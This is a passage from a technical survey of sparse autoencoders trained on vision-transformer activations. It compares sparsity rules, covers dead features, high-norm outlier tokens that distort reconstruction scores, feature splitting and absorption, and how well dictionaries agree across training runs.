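Gated autoencoders reach a similar result with two encoders, one to determine whether a feature is active and the other to determine how strongly. Olson and colleagues compared gated, ReLU and TopK autoencoders on image vectors from DINOv2, CLIP and the older network ResNet. TopK reconstructed unfamiliar kinds of images well, but the choice among the three made little difference to classification.

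### The rules on two patches

Suppose an autoencoder has four features and a batch contains two patches. Patch A is full of detail and has pre-activations 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. Patch B is plain and has pre-activations 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the four feature directions are perpendicular and the positive pre-activations are the correct strengths, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the positive pre-activations that the sparsity rule discards.

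| Rule | Kept from patch A | Kept from patch B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.65 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.5 | 3.0 | none | 1.74 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 1$ | 3.0, 1.2 | none | 0.30 |

ReLU keeps every positive value, so it needs a penalty to become sparse. TopK keeps one feature per patch. JumpReLU keeps only the 3.0 because no other value exceeds the threshold of 1.5.

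BatchTopK keeps two of the eight numbers, because the batch has two patches and $k$ is 1. The two largest are 3.0 and 1.2, both from patch A, so patch B keeps no features and its reconstruction is the typical activation $b$. With the same number of features, BatchTopK has a lower total error than TopK (0.30 against 1.65). The total stays low even though all of patch B's content is lost, because patch B had so little to begin with (0.14 out of 10.74).

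Under BatchTopK, a patch with weak pre-activations can end up with no active features because other patches in the batch, such as those showing brickwork or foliage, have stronger ones. An empty stretch of sky may need no features, but a distant bird in the same sky also produces weak pre-activations and can go unrecorded.

### Matryoshka: dictionaries inside dictionaries

All these rules favor using few active features, which can distort what the features mean. For example, if one feature represents dogs and another represents dalmatians, a dalmatian should activate both. But the autoencoder can use one fewer feature by building the dog direction into the dalmatian feature and leaving the dog feature off. The dog feature then responds to every dog except dalmatians. Researchers call this feature absorption, and the incentive for it increases as the dictionary grows and its features become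 more specific.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, counter absorption by changing the reconstruction loss. They order the features and require several nested groups, each starting from the first feature, to reconstruct the activation without help from the others:

$$L = \sum_{j} \|a - \hat{a}^{(m_j)}\|^2, \qquad \hat{a}^{(m_j)} = z_{1:m_j} D_{1:m_j} + b$$

where $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$ are the group sizes and the last group is the whole dictionary. Wittenmayer and colleagues use six groups for 8,192 features. The smallest has about 65, and these few have to reconstruct every patch as well as they can, so they come to represent broad things such as animals or vegetation. Since the dog feature must work even when the dalmatian feature isn't available, switching it off for dalmatians now raises the loss.

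The Matryoshka design has drawbacks. The decoder runs once for each group during training. A late feature's direction may encode only what the earlier ones leave out, so it can be hard to interpret alone, like "baked potato" with "potato" subtracted. Reconstruction is also slightly worse. In experiments by Pach and colleagues, Matryoshka autoencoders explained two or three percentage points less variance than plain BatchTopK ones of the same width.

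Zaigrajew and colleagues use the same name for a different nesting. Their version applies TopK to the whole dictionary several times, with $k$ roughly doubling from 64 up to the full width, and adds the errors:

$$L = \sum_i \alpha_i \|a - \hat{a}_{k_i}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{a}_{k_i}$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ strongest features. The strongest features differ from image to image, so no feature belongs permanently to the first group. The weights $\alpha_i$ can be equal, or they can be larger for small $k$. After training, the autoencoder can run with any $k$, or with ReLU alone.

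They trained it on CLIP's final image vectors, which have 768 numbers each, using about three million captioned web images, and evaluated it on ImageNet. They report sparsity as the share of features at zero. At a width of 6,144, these shares correspond to the following approximate feature counts.

| Autoencoder | Active features per image | Variance unexplained | Dead features on training data |
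|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 2,750 | 0.2% | 0 |
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.003$ | 2,160 | 0.4% | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 310 | 17.2% | 335 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 610 | 1.1% | 296 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 1,550 | 0.2% | 22 |
| Matryoshka, small $k$ favoured | 1,050 | 0.7% | 4 |

Matryoshka clearly improves on ReLU. With equal weights, it reaches the same 0.2% with 44% fewer active features. Its advantage over TopK is less clear. TopK with $k = 256$ leaves slightly more variance unexplained than the sparser of the Matryoshka models, but uses far fewer features. When Matryoshka was trained with only $k = 128$ and $k = 256$, it reconstructed about as well as the better of two TopK models trained at those values, and its sparsity was similar to that of at least the $k = 128$ model.

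The TopK rows also call for some caution. An autoencoder with $k = 64$ should have 64 active features, but this one has 310, and all 335 of its dead features activated on ImageNet. Both results would make sense if the evaluation used ReLU without the TopK step, which would mean the TopK models ran under conditions they were not trained for.

It is also doubtful whether the Matryoshka codes count as sparse. A vector of 768 numbers needs at most 768 independent directions for an exact reconstruction, and these codes use more than 1,000. Zaigrajew and colleagues matched features to single words. The sparsest code, TopK with $k = 64$, was the easiest to name, with 238 matches under their strictest criteria, compared with 140 for the sparser Matryoshka model and 29 for ReLU with $\lambda = 0.003$.

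The Matryoshka model has a practical advantage when the right $k$ is unknown. Zaigrajew and colleagues rebuilt each vector from its strongest feature, then its two strongest, and so on. TopK models trained with $k = 32$ or 64 stopped improving soon after the number of features reached $k$. The Matryoshka model started slightly behind the $k = 32$ model but soon overtook it and kept improving.

Wittenmayer and colleagues compared the nested-group version with three alternatives on CLIP patches, keeping the rest of their system unchanged. Their results suggest that performance on ordinary tasks is a poor basis for choosing between sparsity rules.

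| Autoencoder | ImageNet accuracy | Average segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka with BatchTopK | 78.8% | 41.4 |
| BatchTopK | 78.9% | 41.1 |
| TopK | 78.7% | 41.3 |
| ReLU with L1 | 77.4% | 41.3 |

The L1 version trailed by just over one percentage point in classification and not at all in segmentation. However, it scored 2.8 on a measure of whether a feature marks the same object part across images, while the other three scored between 14 and 16. Matryoshka mainly differs from BatchTopK here by adding a dictionary ordered from general to specific.

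### Matching pursuit: one feature at a time

The rules so far compute every pre-activation in a single pass. Features with similar directions then tend to score highly together, even when one of them would be enough. Matching pursuit, which signal-processing researchers developed in the 1990s, chooses features in sequence instead. Costa and colleagues turned it into an encoder:

1. Start with the residual $r = a - b$, everything still unexplained.
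2. Compute the overlap $r \cdot D_i$ with every direction and pick the feature $j$ with the largest.
3. Add that overlap to the feature's strength $z_j$.
4. Subtract the feature's contribution: $r \leftarrow r - (r \cdot D_j) D_j$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the code has enough features or the residual is small enough.

A small example shows how TopK and matching pursuit differ. Let the centred activation be $(3, 0.5)$ and the dictionary contain $D_1 = (1, 0)$, $D_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $D_3 = (0, 1)$. The overlaps are 3.0, 2.7 and 0.5. If an encoder used these overlaps as pre-activations, TopK with $k = 2$ would keep the first two features and reconstruct $(5.16, 1.62)$, which counts the part shared by $D_1$ and $D_2$ twice. Matching pursuit takes $D_1$ first, leaving a residual of $(0, 0.5)$. The overlaps are now 0, 0.3 and 0.5, so it takes $D_3$ next and reconstructs the activation exactly.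 A trained TopK encoder learns weights and offsets that reduce the double counting, but it still has to choose all its features at once.

Step 4 leaves a residual that is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, and reduces its squared length by exactly the square of the overlap. Adding a feature therefore never increases the error, so $k$ can be set after training without the risk that comes with TopK.

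Costa and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with a known answer. They built a tree of 20 concepts, including 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption, with child features pointing partly along their parents. Matryoshka avoided absorption in some runs but pushed siblings apart, giving them negative overlaps that the true directions didn't have. Matching pursuit exactly recovered the dictionary and the strengths when the overlap between siblings was 0 or 0.3. It recovered them partially at 0.6, and at 0.9 it tended to activate one child in place of several similar ones. The test suits the method because the children in the tree are perpendicular to their parents.

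They then trained autoencoders with 25 features per dimension on ImageNet activations from SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on class labels. On all four models, matching pursuit autoencoders explained more variance than standard ones at comparable sparsity. They published these results as curves from one training run per setting, so it is hard to say how large the gain is or how much it depends on the random seed.

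The dictionaries differ in structure too. Costa and colleagues measured interference as the largest total overlap between any one direction and a group of others. Matching pursuit had more interference than the standard methods across the whole dictionary, but less among features active on the same token. Similar directions can coexist because the encoder rarely selects them together. The dictionary therefore departs from near-orthogonality, the second condition of the linear representation hypothesis.

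Matching pursuit is slower because every step compares the residual with the whole dictionary. In a direct implementation, a code of 20 features takes about 20 times as much encoder work as a single pass. The method is also greedy, so a poor first choice affects all later ones. Costa and colleagues present it as a tool for finding hierarchical features and don't claim it is better in general. They expect it to fit less well where concepts have no hierarchy.

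### Dead features

A feature that is zero on every token in a batch gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. If it stays at zero in later batches, it doesn't improve while the active features do, and the usable dictionary is smaller than its nominal width. Under TopK, it can then become active only if its pre-activation exceeds those of features that keep improving. A strong L1 penalty early in training can push a feature's pre-activation below zero before the feature has learned to represent anything useful.

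Some precautions at the start of training reduce the number of features that die. Zaigrajew and colleagues initialise $W$ to the transpose of $D$, so that each detector matches its own direction, and $b$ to the centre of the data. Olson and colleagues raise $\lambda$ gradually over the first 5% of training. Three remedies are common for the features that die anyway.

The auxiliary loss gives dead features a task of their own, which is to reconstruct what the active ones missed. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which trained TopK autoencoders on the layers of three vision transformers, uses the 256 dead features with the highest pre-activations:

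$$L_{aux} = \|(a - \hat{a}) - z_{dead} D\|^2$$

This gives them a gradient that points towards unexplained content. The weight $\alpha$ is 1/32, small enough for the main reconstruction loss to dominate. Wittenmayer and colleagues use the same weight and divide the auxiliary loss by the variance of the error.

Resampling is more abrupt. In their language-model work, Bricken and colleagues periodically paused training to find inactive features and restart each with a direction taken from an activation the autoencoder had reconstructed badly.

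As a third remedy, Costa and colleagues add 0.00001 to the pre-activation of any feature that was silent in a batch. This is too small to affect the reconstruction noticeably, but it can raise a pre-activation that is just below zero enough for the feature to receive a gradient again.

Wittenmayer and colleagues used the auxiliary loss in their main run, which ended with fewer than 10 dead features out of 8,192. In their ImageNet tests of other settings, the number of dead features depended on width and sparsity.

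| Width | $k$ | Variance unexplained | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 12 | 16.0% | 4 |
| 8,192 | 6 | 18.7% | 1,266 |
| 8,192 | 12 | 14.8% | 6 |
| 8,192 | 32 | 10.8% | 2 |
| 8,192 | 64 | 7.8% | 10 |
| 8,192 | 128 | 4.3% | 159 |
| 8,192 | 256 | 1.2% | 2,453 |
| about 16,000 | 12 | 14.3% | 472 |

Features die at $k = 6$ because so few can be active on each patch. The deaths at $k = 256$ are more surprising. CLIP's patch vectors have only 512 numbers here, and 256 features reconstruct them almost perfectly. This leaves hardly any error for the auxiliary loss to use in training dead features, which probably explains why 30% of the dictionary stayed inactive.

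Widening the dictionary can also increase the share of dead features in a Matryoshka model. Zaigrajew and colleagues used no revival method because, they said, only TopK had more than 1% dead features. That holds for their Matryoshka models with 6,144 features, but at 12,288 the equally weighted model had 491 dead features, or 4%. Limiting the strengths with a smooth cap reduced this to 172 but made reconstruction slightly worse.

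Published counts of dead features are hard to compare because "dead" has no standard definition. Costa and colleagues apply their push after a feature fails to activate in one batch, while Wittenmayer and colleagues wait for 10 million samples. At 196 patches per image, even the longer period covers about 51,000 images. A concept that appears in one image in 100,000 would have a 60% chance of appearing in none of them. Its feature would then count as dead, and the auxiliary loss could retrain it to represent something more common.

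### Typical settings and the cost of a run

Researchers broadly agree on the optimiser and the order of magnitude of the learning rate. Batch sizes vary far more.

| Work | Width | $k$ | Batch size | Learning rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | 6,144 to 24,576 | 32 to 256 for TopK | 4,096 | 0.00005 to 0.0005 | 20 or 30 |
| Wittenmayer and colleagues | 8,192 | 12 | 16,268 | 0.0001 | 3 |
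| Costa and colleagues | 25 × $d$ | varied | 8,000 | up to 0.0005 | 50 |
| Pach and colleagues | 1 to 64 × $d$ | 20 | 4,096 | $0.128/\sqrt{c}$ | 320 |
| Olson and colleagues | 8 to 32 × $d$ | 4 to 256 for TopK | 64 | 0.0001 | 3 |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | set per layer | set per layer | 512 | 0.0002 | 50 |

The best learning rate depends on the sparsity rule. Zaigrajew and colleagues settled on 0.00005 for ReLU, 0.0001 for Matryoshka and 0.0005 for TopK, so a comparison that trains every rule at the same rate may favour one of them. Pach and colleagues lower the rate as the dictionary grows, to 0.001 at 16,384 features. Wittenmayer and colleagues build each batch from all 196 patches of 83 images, which explains its odd size. Such a batch is less varied than a shuffled one, and BatchTopK applies a single limit on feature activations across all 83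 images.

Choosing $k$ and the width usually means training many autoencoders. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tried a range of both and fitted the reconstruction loss with

$$L(c, k) = e^{s_0 + s_1 \ln k + s_2 \ln c + s_3 \ln k \ln c} + e^{s_4 + s_5 \ln k}$$

where $s_0$ to $s_5$ are constants fitted for each layer. The formula accounted for at least 99% of the variation in every layer of the three models. Its second part doesn't contain the width, so it sets a floor that only a larger $k$ can lower. For each layer, the researchers then picked a combination that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed more active features or a wider dictionary to get there, except for the last two.

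Each of those autoencoders took 12 to 14 hours to train on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. The stated batch size of 512 probably refers to images, because if it referred to tokens, 50 passes over ImageNet in that time would need more than 500 updates per second.

A rough calculation supports the stated training time. Each training step takes about $12dc$ arithmetic operations per vector: $4dc$ to encode and decode, and twice that for the gradients. With $d = 768$ dimensions and $c = 6{,}144$ features, that is about 57 million operations. Fifty passes over ImageNet's 334 million DINOv2-B tokens then take about $9.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or a little over seven hours on a card running at its peak of about 35 trillion operations per second. Actual training takes longer because no card sustains its peak in practice and loading the data also takes time.

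Training on one vector per image takes far less compute. Thirty passes over three million image vectors take about $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations at the same width, or less than three minutes at that peak rate. Pach and colleagues and Zaigrajew and colleagues each used a single A100, a data-centre card. Patch-token studies take a lot of compute because they train many autoencoders. Training one for every layer of three 12-layer models would take between 430 and 500 hours on the RTX 3090, not counting any search for the right $k$ and width.

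## High-norm tokens and misleading reconstruction scores

An autoencoder can explain almost 99% of the variance in a vision model's patch tokens and still miss a third of the variance among ordinary patches. This happens when the model produces very large vectors for a few patches, because squared error gives those vectors most of the weight.

### Where the large vectors come from

The norm of a vector is its length. Darcet and colleagues found that most patch tokens at the output of the largest DINOv2 model had norms below 100, while 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers are the background patches in which the model stores information about the whole image, and their norms were roughly ten times those of the other tokens. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training.

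Linear classifiers showed that outlier tokens contain less information than normal tokens about their patch's position, but more about the whole image. The classifiers predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from a normal token and 22.8% of the time from an outlier. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, they identified the right class for 17.1% of images from a single normal token, 79.1% from a single outlier and 87.3% from the CLS token. In models trained with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches.

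Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the large vectors to a handful of neurons. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, an open reproduction of CLIP, fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6 had consistently high activations on the outlier patches. The researchers could move the outliers to any token by copying those activations to it, including an empty token added to the input. This "test-time register" needs no retraining. Setting the neurons to zero instead lowered the model's zero-shot ImageNet performance by about 20%, so the model needs the large vectors somewhere.

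The position of high-norm tokens, or outliers, in the image means little. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) took two crops of the same photograph, offset by one patch, and compared where the CLS token's attention went in the area the crops shared. In DINOv2, attention to ordinary patches moved by an average of 0.6 patches between the crops, while attention to outliers moved by an average of 7.0 patches.

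Model size doesn't reliably predict which models have outliers. Darcet and colleagues saw them only in the three largest DINOv2 models, but Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found them in small models from other families, including base-sized OpenCLIP. They also confirmed that DINOv2-B has none at its output, but Ro and colleagues found outliers one layer earlier.

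### How one direction dominates the score

Suppose an image has 256 patches, 250 with norm 1 and six with norm 10. The squared norms add up to 250 for the ordinary patches and 600 for the six outliers, so 2% of the patches account for 71% of the total. The outliers also tend to point the same way. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the token, scaled by its activation, so large vectors produced by the same few neurons have nearly the same direction. This direction can become the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most.

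The effect on the reconstruction score follows from Pythagoras. Let $u$ be the first principal component, with length 1, and let $e = a - \hat{a}$ be the reconstruction error. The error has a part along $u$ and a part $e_\perp$ perpendicular to it:

$$\|e\|^2 = (e \cdot u)^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2$$

The variance of the activations splits in the same way. If the total is $V$ and $u$ accounts for a share $w$, then $wV$ lies along $u$ and $(1-w)V$ lies outside it. Let $F$ be the share of variance unexplained, that is, the average squared error divided by the variance. Averaging the equation above and dividing by $V$ gives

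$$F_{total} = w\,F_u + (1-w)\,F_{content}$$

Here $F_u$ is the unexplained share of the variance along $u$, and $F_{content}$ is the unexplained share of everything else. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use this split and call the variance outside $u$ content variance. An autoencoder usually reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, which makes $F_u$ close to zero and leaves

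$$F_{content} \approx \frac{F_{total}}{1-w}$$

Delisle and Tan measured these quantities on patch tokens from layer 8 (counting from zero) of DINOv2-B without registers. The longest patch vector was 57 times the median length, and $u$ accounted for 96.19% of the variance. Their BatchTopK autoencoders, with 6,144 features and an average of 32 active per token, left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34.3% of the content variance. These figures fit the formula, since $0.0381 \times 0.343 = 0.0131$. Practically all the error is therefore outside $u$, and the total score understates the content error by a factor of 26. A method that reproduced only $u$ would explain 96.2% of the variance.

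Language models can be worse. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance while leaving 33.0% of the content variance unexplained.

Ro and colleagues' scores for a later layer of DINOv2-B show a similar pattern. Their autoencoder left 3.9% of the variance unexplained over all patches and 0.1% over the outliers. The average cosine similarity between a token and its reconstruction was 0.911. A token with that similarity has a squared error of at least 17% of its squared length, so the 3.9% describes a typical patch poorly.

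### Removing the direction before training

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, takes the dominant direction out of the autoencoder's task:

1. Compute the mean activation and $u$ from the training data.
2. Subtract the mean from each activation, then subtract the part along $u$.
3. Train the autoencoder on the remainder.
4. After decoding, add the removed part and the mean back.

The model being studied still receives its large vectors, at the cost of one extra stored number per token.

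In language models, the main benefit of bypass was that it made the most important features reproducible across training runs. TopK has no penalty on strength, so it can build a direction equally well from many combinations of partly aligned features, and each run produces a different combination. These features rank as highly important because removing them does a lot of damage. In the affected models, bypass raised the share of the 50 most important features with a match in another run from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Content error also fell, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others.

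The vision results are weaker. In the table below, a feature recurs if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that of a feature from another run.

| Patch tokens | Variance along $u$ | Longest vector ÷ median | Total unexplained | Content unexplained | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| DINOv2-B with bypass | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 33.3% | 16.6% |
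| Test-time register, 2 neurons moved | 75.7% | 19 | 8.5% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| Test-time register, 50 neurons moved | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |
| DINOv2-B trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |

Bypass lowered the content error from 34.3% to 33.3%. Removing a random direction instead left it at 34.4%, so the gain is probably real. The relative improvement of 3% is typical of the language models other than Qwen. Bypass may have had little capacity to free up. In three of the language models, about 63 of the 64 active features for a token with a massive activation went to the dominant direction. BatchTopK allows fewer active features for such tokens. In Ro and colleagues' DINOv2-B autoencoder, which also used BatchTopK, outliers had about seven active features on average, compared with 29 for all patches.

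The drop in recurring features, from 28.8% to 16.6%, is harder to explain. In language models, the rate for the whole dictionary barely changed in most cases. Even in DINOv2, the median similarity between a feature and its best match rose slightly, from 0.395 to 0.419. Perhaps many features in the standard dictionaries pointed partly along $u$, which made them similar enough to count as matches even when their other components differed. Delisle and Tan don't test this. They also don't rank the vision features by importance, so it is unknown whether vision models share the main benefit seen in language models.

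The vision experiment was small, with 512 training images and 128 test images from CIFAR-100. These photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so each patch covers at most about four of the original pixels. The training images give 131,072 patch vectors, and each run went through them about 310 times. Even the smallest dictionaries that Koriagin and colleagues tested on a language model needed at least 8 million vectors. Better training data could well lower the content error and raise the agreement between runs. The formula holds regardless of the data, but the 96% share might differ on ordinary photographs.

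The last row of the table shows how misleading total error is when comparing models. The autoencoder for the model with registers has 33 times the total error of the one for standard DINOv2-B, but only 1.3 times the content error. Content error is also higher when 50 neurons are redirected in the standard model. One possible reason for both differences is that outlier patches also contain some large, easily reconstructed variation outside $u$. If so, the 34.3% for standard DINOv2-B is too favourable, and the error on ordinary patches alone would be more informative.

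### What registers and outliers encode

Adding registers solves the problem for patch tokens by moving the global information into the registers, but an autoencoder trained on every token still has to represent that information. In the 32,000-feature dictionary for DINOv2-B with registers, Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that activate only on registers and one that activates only on the CLS token. The register features they inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style, rather than to particular objects.

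Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, trained autoencoders on four sets of ImageNet activations from layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model (DINOv2-S): only the registers, only the high-norm outliers, all tokens from the standard model, and all tokens from the model with registers. The last set gave the highest variance explained, 80.9%. The standard model's full set gave the highest cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, while the register-only and outlier-only autoencoders reached only about 0.63. The sparsity rule is unclear, because the methods section describes ReLU with an L1 penalty but a figure caption gives TopK with six active features.

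A vision-language model, Gemma 3, wrote captions for the nine patches that activated each feature most. The captions linked register features to high-level concepts and outlier features to texture and background. Varma and colleagues conclude that outliers act as a "texture sink", a place where the vision model puts structural and textural information.

There are two reasons to doubt this. First, an outlier token no longer holds much information about its own patch, so a caption of that patch describes where outliers occur, which is mostly plain background, and not necessarily what the token encodes. Second, it is unclear how abnormal these tokens were. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms, a share that Darcet and colleagues had measured in the largest DINOv2 model, but a fixed percentage selects some patches whether or not any are abnormal. At the output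 of DINOv2-S, Baxevanakis and colleagues found no clear outliers, and the highest-norm tokens were hardly better than others for classifying the image (57.0% against 55.6%). Layer 8 may differ, but the norms there need to be checked.

Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active features for each image. This lowered the cosine similarity between the model's representation and the original by 48.17% for register features and 0.31% for outlier features. But removing the five *least* active register features lowered it by 47.05%, so the result is weak evidence about what the individual features mean. Replacing one whole register with its average had almost no effect, while replacing a second caused an abrupt drop of about 0.50. They take this as a sign that the registers work as a shared buffer that can tolerate losing only one. Poor reconstruction may also contribute, since a register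 rebuilt with a similarity of 0.63 is already far from the original before anyone removes a feature.

### Checks before and after training

The first check is to plot a histogram of token norms at the layer the autoencoder will use, with patch tokens and registers shown separately. A norm cut-off chosen for one model doesn't carry over to another. Ro and colleagues used 60 for a base-sized CLIP, 150 for a base-sized SigLIP 2 and 500 for a base-sized DeiT3, which was trained on class labels. The ratio of the largest norm to the median is easier to compare across models.

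Computing $w$ requires only the covariance matrix of a sample of activations, which is 768 × 768 for DINOv2-B. If $w$ is large, the content error should appear alongside the total error, preferably with a separate value for ordinary patches.

If a model has a version with registers, that version is usually better for studying patch features. The registers can go into a separate autoencoder or be left out. Test-time registers are an option for other models, but the norms need checking again afterwards, because moving two neurons in DINOv2-B left 75.7% of the variance along $u$. SigLIP 2 is more complicated, because *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found two separate sources of outliers in one SigLIP 2 model and had to apply the method recursively.

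Dividing every activation by the same number, as Varma and colleagues do, leaves the outliers just as dominant. Scaling each token to the same length reduces their weight, but the score then depends on whether the error is measured on the rescaled or the original activations. For one GPT-2 dictionary trained with this per-token scaling, Delisle and Tan found that the content error was 1.03 times the total error on the rescaled activations and 10.9 times the total on the original ones.

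Excluding the outliers from training is simpler, but the autoencoder then can't reconstruct them. When Delisle and Tan tried this on GPT-2, content error on ordinary tokens fell from 13.6% to 13.4%, but over all tokens the squared content error rose to 77 times the content variance. Anyone who filters the training data this way has to apply the same filter when searching for top images.

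## Dictionary size and agreement between training runs

A wider dictionary lets an autoencoder reconstruct activations more accurately, though in Wittenmayer and colleagues' CLIP autoencoders the second doubling of width helped less than the first. Width also changes what the features represent, and retraining with a different random seed can produce a largely different dictionary. Both effects matter for a published list of labelled features, because readers will take it as a description of the vision model rather than of one training run.

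### Feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, several narrower features can replace a broad one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines this splitting through the sets of inputs on which features activate. If $\theta$ is the set for the broad feature and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the sets for the narrow ones, then

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

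so the narrow features cover the same inputs with almost no overlap. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the term for cases where no general feature remains, and gives an example from language: features for commas and for question marks, but none for punctuation. An image dictionary with the same problem might have features for forty dog breeds and none for dogs.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives a visual example from CLIP. One feature in a dictionary of 3,072 responded to golden retrievers. A dictionary of 12,288 had six features with similar directions, which responded to details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. These six don't fit the set definition exactly, because the retriever feature split into overlapping aspects. For any two of the six, between 32% and 50% of the images that activated at least one activated both.

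Both dictionaries came from ConSDL, a training method that Choi and colleagues propose. Width alone doesn't explain the split, because ReLU and TopK autoencoders of the same two sizes kept a nearly identical retriever feature, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98 between the small and large dictionaries. The larger dictionaries also had about 128 active features per token, compared with 32 for the smaller ones, so the comparison changes both the width and the number of active features.

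### Feature absorption

Absorption leaves a general feature in place but with gaps, like the dog feature that is off for dalmatians. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* uses tennis and tennis racket features as an example, and a simple calculation with them shows how absorption lowers the training loss. Let $T$ and $R$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the two concepts, and suppose the activation is $T + R$. Two features of strength 1 reconstruct it exactly. If the racket feature's direction turns to $(T+R)/\sqrt{2}$, that feature alone reconstructs it exactly with a strength of 1.41. The number of active features falls from two to one, and the L1 penalty falls by 29%. The tennis feature then responds to courts and nets but not to rackets, and anyone who trusts its label will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent tennis in a racket picture.

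There is also a soft form, in which the general feature weakens before it switches off. Suppose the racket direction absorbs only a share $\alpha$ of the tennis direction. With strengths $t$ for tennis and $r$ for racket, the same activation becomes

$$tT + rR = (t - \alpha r)\,T + r\,(\alpha T + R)$$

leaving aside the rescaling to length 1. Each unit of racket strength now takes $\alpha$ away from tennis. With $t = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a racket strength of 1 halves the tennis feature's strength, and a racket strength of 2 brings it to zero.

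*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* detects hard absorption by measuring how often the general feature is active when the specific one is. It detects the soft form by measuring the rank correlation between the general feature's strength and that of its strongest specific feature, on inputs where at least one specific feature is active. Both forms systematically damaged the hierarchies in the vision autoencoders it tested. However, a low correlation can also occur without absorption. For example, a close-up of a racket is strong evidence of a racket but weaker evidence of tennis, because the racket could be for squash.

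### Measuring agreement between runs

To compare two dictionaries, researchers pair their features one to one, choosing the pairing that gives the highest average cosine similarity. For dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ with $c$ directions of length 1, the agreement is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} D_i \cdot D'_{\pi(i)}$$

where $\pi$ assigns each feature of the first dictionary a different partner in the second. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best assignment. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries contain the same directions, possibly in a different order. Unrelated dictionaries score a little above zero, because the algorithm can choose among thousands of partners. For a few thousand random directions in 768 dimensions, the score would be somewhat over 0.1.

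Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained autoencoders four times on the same ImageNet activations, changing only the random seed. Agreement between runs was 0.54 for TopK dictionaries trained on DINOv2. In one comparison, the second most important feature for recognising rabbits had no good counterpart in another run, where the best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take a score near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts recur and half are new. The average would be the same if every feature were about 57 degrees from its partner, so the distribution of similarities also matters. In a 12,288-feature ReLU dictionary for CLIP, Choi and colleagues found about 4,000 features with an average similarity above 0.7 to their partners in two other runs. By that standard, only about a third of the dictionary recurred.

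If a feature appears in only one run, its label may describe an accident of training. A concept's absence from a dictionary is equally hard to interpret, because another run may produce a feature for it. This applies to the "Brazil" comparison between CLIP and DINOv2, which used a single dictionary for each model. Retraining also makes many existing labels useless, because the new dictionary has no matching features.

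High agreement between runs is useful evidence that a dictionary is right, but not proof, because two runs can make the same mistake. Choi and colleagues generated synthetic activations from known dictionaries and compared agreement between runs with recovery of the true directions. Agreement and recovery had a correlation of 0.90 across methods and settings.

### Archetypal autoencoders

In an ordinary autoencoder, training can place a direction anywhere in the activation space. The archetypal autoencoder that Fel and colleagues propose requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In its original form, the average could draw on every activation in the dataset, but with 250 million tokens and 3,840 features this would take about a trillion weights. They therefore first group the activations with k-means clustering and keep only the cluster centres, or centroids. The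 dictionary is

$$D = SC, \qquad S_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j S_{ij} = 1$$

where each row of $C$ is a centroid and each row of $S$ holds the weights for one feature. Training adjusts $S$ and leaves $C$ fixed. After every step, the software sets negative weights to zero and rescales each row to sum to one. The encoder and the sparsity rule can be those of any other autoencoder.

Centroids lie inside the cloud of activations, so their averages can't reach its extremes, and reconstruction suffers. The relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction:

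$$D = SC + \Lambda$$

A constant $\delta$ limits the size of the correction $\Lambda$. The main comparison used DINOv2 and dictionaries of 2,000 features, with about 200 active per token.

| Method | Variance explained | Agreement | Largest overlap of two directions | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
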